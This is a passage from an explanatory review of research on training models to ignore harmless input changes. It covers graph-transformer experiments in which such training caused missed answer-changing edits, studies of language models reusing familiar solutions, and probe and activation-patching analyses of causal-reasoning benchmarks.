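A single connecting road can't be part of any loop, so the original labels stay the same however many towns the attachment contains. Two connecting roads create the loop B–D–E–C, on which B–C is the most expensive road. The one-road attachment therefore provably preserves the answer, while the other two attachments change it. An independent algorithm checked every answer-changing edit in the experiment.

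The main model was a graph transformer, which uses attention to process graphs. It had about 15 million parameters and was trained on a million graphs with 16 towns each. Its published accuracy was measured on graphs with 64 towns. When it solved one of these graphs perfectly, attaching another 64 towns by one road changed at least one original label 53–66% of the time. Adding the same towns with no connecting road had almost as large an effect, so the problem was the added towns themselves. The rates are high partly because each graph has about 200 roads and a single changed label counts as a failure.

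### Fewer false alarms, more missed changes

Dong and Qin then trained new copies of the model to ignore one-road attachments, using graphs and attachments of 16 towns each. Every attachment in training was harmless. Some copies learned from the correct labels of the enlarged graphs, a method called targeted augmentation. They trained others with a penalty of weight λ, which was either a consistency loss or a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls together the internal representations of the same road in both versions of the graph.

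In the table, a false alarm is a change in the model's label for any original road after a harmless attachment. A response is a change in the model's label for a road whose correct label changed. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | False alarms | Response to two-road attachment | Response to cost change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
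| Augmentation | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss (λ = 10) | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Consistency loss only (λ = 10) | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Contrastive loss (λ = 1) | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 |
| Contrastive loss (λ = 10) | 0.91 | 69.4 | 99.5 |

Accuracy on unedited graphs hardly changed, with F1 between 0.998 and 0.999 for every model, so the training worked by the usual measures. But the trained models had also stopped responding to many attachments that did change the answer. Of the same 1,000 two-road attachments, the ordinary model responded to between 179 and 354 that a trained model didn't, depending on the method and run. The reverse happened in only 6 to 16 cases.

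Training with the consistency loss alone removed 2.4 false alarms per 100 harmless attachments but added 31.6 missed changes per 100 attachments that changed the answer. If both kinds of mistake count equally, training makes the model worse overall when more than about 7% of attachments change the answer.

Plain augmentation caused much of the loss by itself, so the problem isn't specific to consistency penalties. The training never included an attachment that mattered, so a model could satisfy it by ignoring attachments. Dong and Qin did not identify how the models did this internally.

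### Why the choice of control reverses the verdict

Testing with only the cost change would have made the training look clearly successful. For graphs that a model had solved perfectly, Dong and Qin calculated how often it both ignored a harmless attachment and correctly handled a cost change. This combined score rose from 97.0% to 98.9% after augmentation with the consistency loss. The cost change adds no towns, so a model can respond to it perfectly while ignoring everything attached to the graph.

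The trained models responded to at least 99% of even the smallest third of the cost changes on graphs they had solved, which is evidence against the objection that cost changes are simply easier to notice. However, the two controls also differ in other ways. The two-road attachments used connecting roads with unusually low costs, and the researchers kept only attachments that changed an answer. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of control can reverse the conclusion, but it does not prove that attachment is responsible.

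On graphs with 64 towns, the harm from training was visible without any special control. The ordinary models had an F1 of 0.960–0.964, and the trained ones had 0.761–0.942. The trained models also responded less to both answer-changing edits.

Results were worse for a second type of network, which passes information only along roads. Augmentation with a consistency loss reduced false alarms only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.3%. The network also became less sensitive to two-road attachments, with its response falling from 82.5% to 75.1% at λ = 1 and to 64.4% at λ = 10.

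The gallbladder scan is therefore a weak test of a language model trained on reordered options. It shows whether the model still uses the scan, much as the cost change shows whether the graph model still uses costs. A matched test would reorder the options in a question whose answer depends on their order, such as one with the option "both of the first two". A model that had learned to ignore order entirely would fail it.

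Gupta, Zhang and Jin's trained models followed correct suggestions much less often. This test is close to a matched control, but the suggestions contained no evidence. In a stricter control, the user would mention a real finding, such as an earlier appendix removal, in the same place and style as the misleading suggestions used in training.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Dong and Qin also removed the false alarms without losing sensitivity. They divided each graph into blocks, the largest parts that stay connected when any single town disappears. Whether a road belongs to the tree depends only on its own block, so they ran the same network on each block separately.

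On the small map, the triangle A–B–C is one block. Attaching new towns by one road adds new blocks but leaves the triangle unchanged, so the network receives the same input and gives the same answer. Attaching them by two roads merges them with the triangle into a larger block, which the network processes as a whole.

Running the ordinary model this way removed every false alarm. It still responded to 98.1% of two-road attachments and 99.5% of cost changes, and its accuracy didn't change. A model can therefore be both stable and sensitive on this task. The trained models recovered only part of the sensitivity they had lost. For augmentation with the consistency loss at λ = 10, the response to two-road attachments rose from 68.9% to 73.4%, so most of the loss was in the network's weights.

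The method also worked on a second task, finding shortest routes, where it again produced no false alarms and the model responded to 94–98% of attachments that changed the answer. But it requires knowing in advance which parts of the input can affect which parts of the answer. Set-LLM uses similar knowledge, with insensitivity to option order built in. Nobody has an equivalent rule for which rewordings of a medical question matter.

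Dong and Qin suggest adding answer-changing attachments to the training, but did not test this. It would be the graph version of counterfactual augmentation, which can itself teach a model to neglect features that nobody edited. Their experiments also used small networks trained from scratch on artificial graphs. A large language model has learned from far more varied data, which could make it less likely to adopt a crude rule like ignoring every addition.

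### Language models that kept a familiar solution

Language models also miss changes in tests, though it is less clear why. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of the time 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4, altered the tasks by changing one word at a time, for example "max" to "min". The researchers then ran the programs the models wrote on the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had presumably solved the old task.

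When the function kept its descriptive name, 54% of the programs failed the old tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the change. When a neutral word replaced the name, this rose to 66%. The name apparently helped the models recall a well-known problem and its solution. The versions that reasoned before answering were no better at noticing changed words.

Both percentages are rough. The word changes accumulated over as many as ten steps, so the percentages don't measure the effect of a single edit. A program could fail the old tests because it was broken, and 8–15% of problems went unsolved before any edit. Some edits may also have left the old solution valid. The researchers acknowledge that they should have written new tests for the altered tasks.

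Like the audits of current models, the study can't isolate the effect of invariance training, and memorised solutions would produce the same result. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports similar behaviour in mathematics, where models applied a familiar shortcut to problems altered so that it no longer worked. In a comparison set, the wording changed about as much but the old method still applied, so the amount of text changed can't explain the failures.

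Newer tests pair both types of edit more carefully. Chen and colleagues asked seven language models to judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Harmless edits changed only a claim's style. Other edits broadened the claim, for example from one river basin to all of them, or made it sound more certain. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. They were better at detecting that a claim had been broadened to cover more cases than that it had been made more certain. The second figure is low partly because of the study's design. The models gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under harmless edits, so a judge could lower its score after a meaningful edit without changing its verdict.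 It still makes sense to compare models at the same level of stability, because a model that rarely changes any verdict will look both stable and insensitive.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) pairs harmless rewordings of mathematics problems with edits that make a problem unanswerable. A good model should keep its answer after a rewording but decline to answer an impossible question. The stronger models handled the rewordings well. This test doesn't isolate the effect of invariance training either.

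### Was information lost or misread?

These tests measure only a model's answers. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) also examined what happened inside language models when training made them less sensitive to names. The experiments used CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and probability.

In one question, a husband sets the alarm with a probability of 77%. The alarm rings with a probability of 76% if he sets it and 26% if he doesn't. The task is to decide whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The probability of ringing is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26, or about 64.5%, so the answer is no. Replacing "husband" and "alarm" with X₂ and X₃ doesn't affect the calculation, but it sometimes changes models' answers.

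Yu considers two explanations. The model may lose information it needs when the names disappear, or it may still contain the information but fail to use it properly. To test these explanations, Yu trained models on 1,500 questions in both versions, with the correct answers and a consistency loss on the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table shows accuracy on 200 new questions before and after training, in percent. The last column is accuracy with the original names minus accuracy with placeholders, in percentage points.

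| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 86.8 | 54.5 → 89.3 | 8.0 → −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5 → 95.5 | 58.0 → 95.0 | 3.5 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 → 94.5 | 51.5 → 94.8 | 2.5 → −0.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5 → 55.0 | 54.0 → 55.0 | 4.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 → 98.0 | 56.5 → 99.5 | 4.5 → −1.5 |

The gap was small before training, so closing it is less impressive than it looks. On 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's gap was about two points, which wasn't clearly different from zero. The untrained models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose when the names were removed. Training mainly made most models much better at both versions of CLadder. Yu treats the result as a basic check and relies more on two other benchmarks.

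### Transfer to CRASS and e-CARE

CRASS questions are about what would have happened if some event had been different, and e-CARE questions are about likely causes and effects. Models trained only on CLadder were tested on both, again with original names and with placeholders. On all 274 prepared CRASS questions, the gap between the two versions fell from 35.0 to 23.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.4 to 16.8 for Qwen2.5-14B. On 1,000 e-CARE questions, it fell only slightly, from 20.7 to 18.7 points for the 7B model and from 23.2 to 22.4 for the 14B model. Llama improved on both benchmarks in samples of 200, while Qwen2.5-32B improved on CRASS and got slightly worse on e-CARE.

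The CRASS result is good evidence that the training taught something that applies beyond CLadder. But every test used the same kind of edit, so the improvement may still be narrow. When Yu used VAR_A and VAR_B as placeholders instead of X₁ and X₂, the gap between Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy with the original names and with placeholders grew from 8.5 points before training to 14.5 after. Accuracy with those placeholders rose from 53.0% to 77.5%, but accuracy with the original names rose more.

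The edit may also remove more of the information needed to answer a question on these benchmarks than on CLadder. A CLadder question states every probability needed to answer it, but questions about everyday causes depend on what the words mean, so replacing a word with X₁ can remove the evidence for the right answer. If so, part of the remaining gap isn't due to fragility, and a model that closed the gap completely would have had to answer some questions without that evidence.

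Most of the benefit came from training on both versions, as in the earlier experiments on wording. On the 274 CRASS questions, Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell to 18.2 points without the consistency loss and to 23.4 points with it. The loss made the model's intermediate answer probabilities agree more closely between versions but, like the penalties in PPCL and CoIN, it improved an internal measure more than it improved the answers.

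### What the probes can show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. Yu trained one to identify which set of names a CLadder question used, from the hidden state at the end of the original version, then tested it on the placeholder version, which removes the names but keeps other clues to the story, such as the word "ringing". If training had taught the model to discard the story, the probe should have scored lower afterwards. Its score instead rose from 48.0% to 69.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.5% to 70.5% on Qwen2.5-32B.

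This result is evidence against the idea that training closed the gap by erasing the story. But whether the story is about husbands or something else doesn't affect the correct answer, so the probe doesn't show that the model kept the information it needed. Training also made the hidden states of the two versions more alike, so a probe trained on one version would work better on the other even if neither contained more information than before.

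*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that a probe can separate cases with a property from cases without it perfectly and still respond to an unrelated property. Suppose T and N are unrelated properties, each either 0 or 1. A probe that computes T and a probe that computes T + 0.5N both rank every case with T above every case without it, but only the second probe's output changes when N changes.

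Real probes behaved this way when T and N often occurred together in their training data. Klein trained probes to read a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B. Among equally accurate probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54–83% of the usual difference between good and bad service. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two opinions. A probe for names in CLadder could likewise respond to anything that often appears with them, such as the type of question.

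Similar hidden states are not a reliable sign of understanding either. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning sometimes altered a model's internal geometry more than changing the meaning did. In Yu's experiments, training brought the hidden states for the two versions of e-CARE questions closer together in all three Qwen models, but the accuracy gap between the versions barely shrank or even grew.

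### What activation patching can show

A probe can only show that information is present. Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer, by copying it from one run of a model into another. Yu ran an untrained model on the original question and saved its hidden state at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. Yu then ran the model on the placeholder version and replaced the corresponding state with the saved one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the patched run gave the same answer as the original version on 97% of questions, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.5%.

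Control experiments used hidden states from other questions. The table shows how often the patched run's answer matched the model's answer to the original version of the question being tested.

| Source of the copied state (Qwen2.5-7B) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, original names | 97.0% | 60.5% |
| Random other question | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| Other question with the same predicted answer | 96.5% | 62.0% |
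| Other question with a different predicted answer | 17.5% | 41.0% |

Yu concludes that the copied state controls the answer, and the controls support this. But a state from an unrelated question worked just as well if the model had given that question the same answer. The patch therefore seems to transfer little more than the "yes" or "no" that the model has already reached by that layer. The patch also copies its information from the original version, so it can't show that the placeholder version already contained it. A patch at an earlier layer, or one that separated the numbers from the final decision, would test Yu's explanation better.

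Yu also looked for a single correction that would turn the hidden states of placeholder questions into those of the originals. None of the corrections closed the gap on the causal benchmarks, and some lowered accuracy. Yu takes this to mean that the right correction depends on the question. The failure on CLadder is weak evidence because the gap there was so small, but the corrections also failed on CRASS, where the gap was large. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that the internal changes behind a model's failures on reworded questions depend on the input, even when different rewordings affect the model in related ways.

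### Where the repair failed

The Phi-3-mini results show why testers should report both accuracies and not just the gap between them. The gap closed mainly because accuracy with the original names fell. When Yu trained a different part of the network, the gap closed completely, but both accuracies ended at 49%, no better than guessing.

Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed, with a gap of 3.5 points after training and a less accurate probe, whereas Qwen2.5-3B succeeded. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Phi-3-mini failed despite being larger than Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose on both versions and the gap closed, but the model's intermediate answer probabilities for the two versions moved further apart. It seems to have learned to produce the right answers without processing the two versions more similarly.

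Mistral-7B reached 99.5% on CLadder with placeholders, but its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Better reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain its CLadder score, and it may have learned regularities in how CLadder's questions are built. With gentler training, it scored 45.5% on GSM8K but only about 60% on both versions of CLadder. The other main models showed no such collapse, though Yu tested each ability on only 200 questions.

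Yu does not claim that the successful models understand causes. Closing the gap can't prove deeper causal understanding, and the experiments don't show that a model has learned a procedure for causal reasoning. Training may instead have adjusted how the model turns its hidden states into a decision. The internal evidence is strongest against the explanation that the models closed the gap by erasing the story.

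The main experiments also lack edits that change the answer, although CLadder is well suited to them because its correct answers follow from the stated probabilities. For example, if the question is edited so that the alarm rings only 30% of the time when the husband sets it, the overall probability of ringing falls to about 29% and the answer becomes yes. The trained models' high accuracy on new questions suggests that many of them would notice the change. Dong and Qin's results are a reason to run a second test, closer to the training, that keeps the placeholders but asks about a different one. A model trained to ignore variable names might also have stopped tracking which variable is which.
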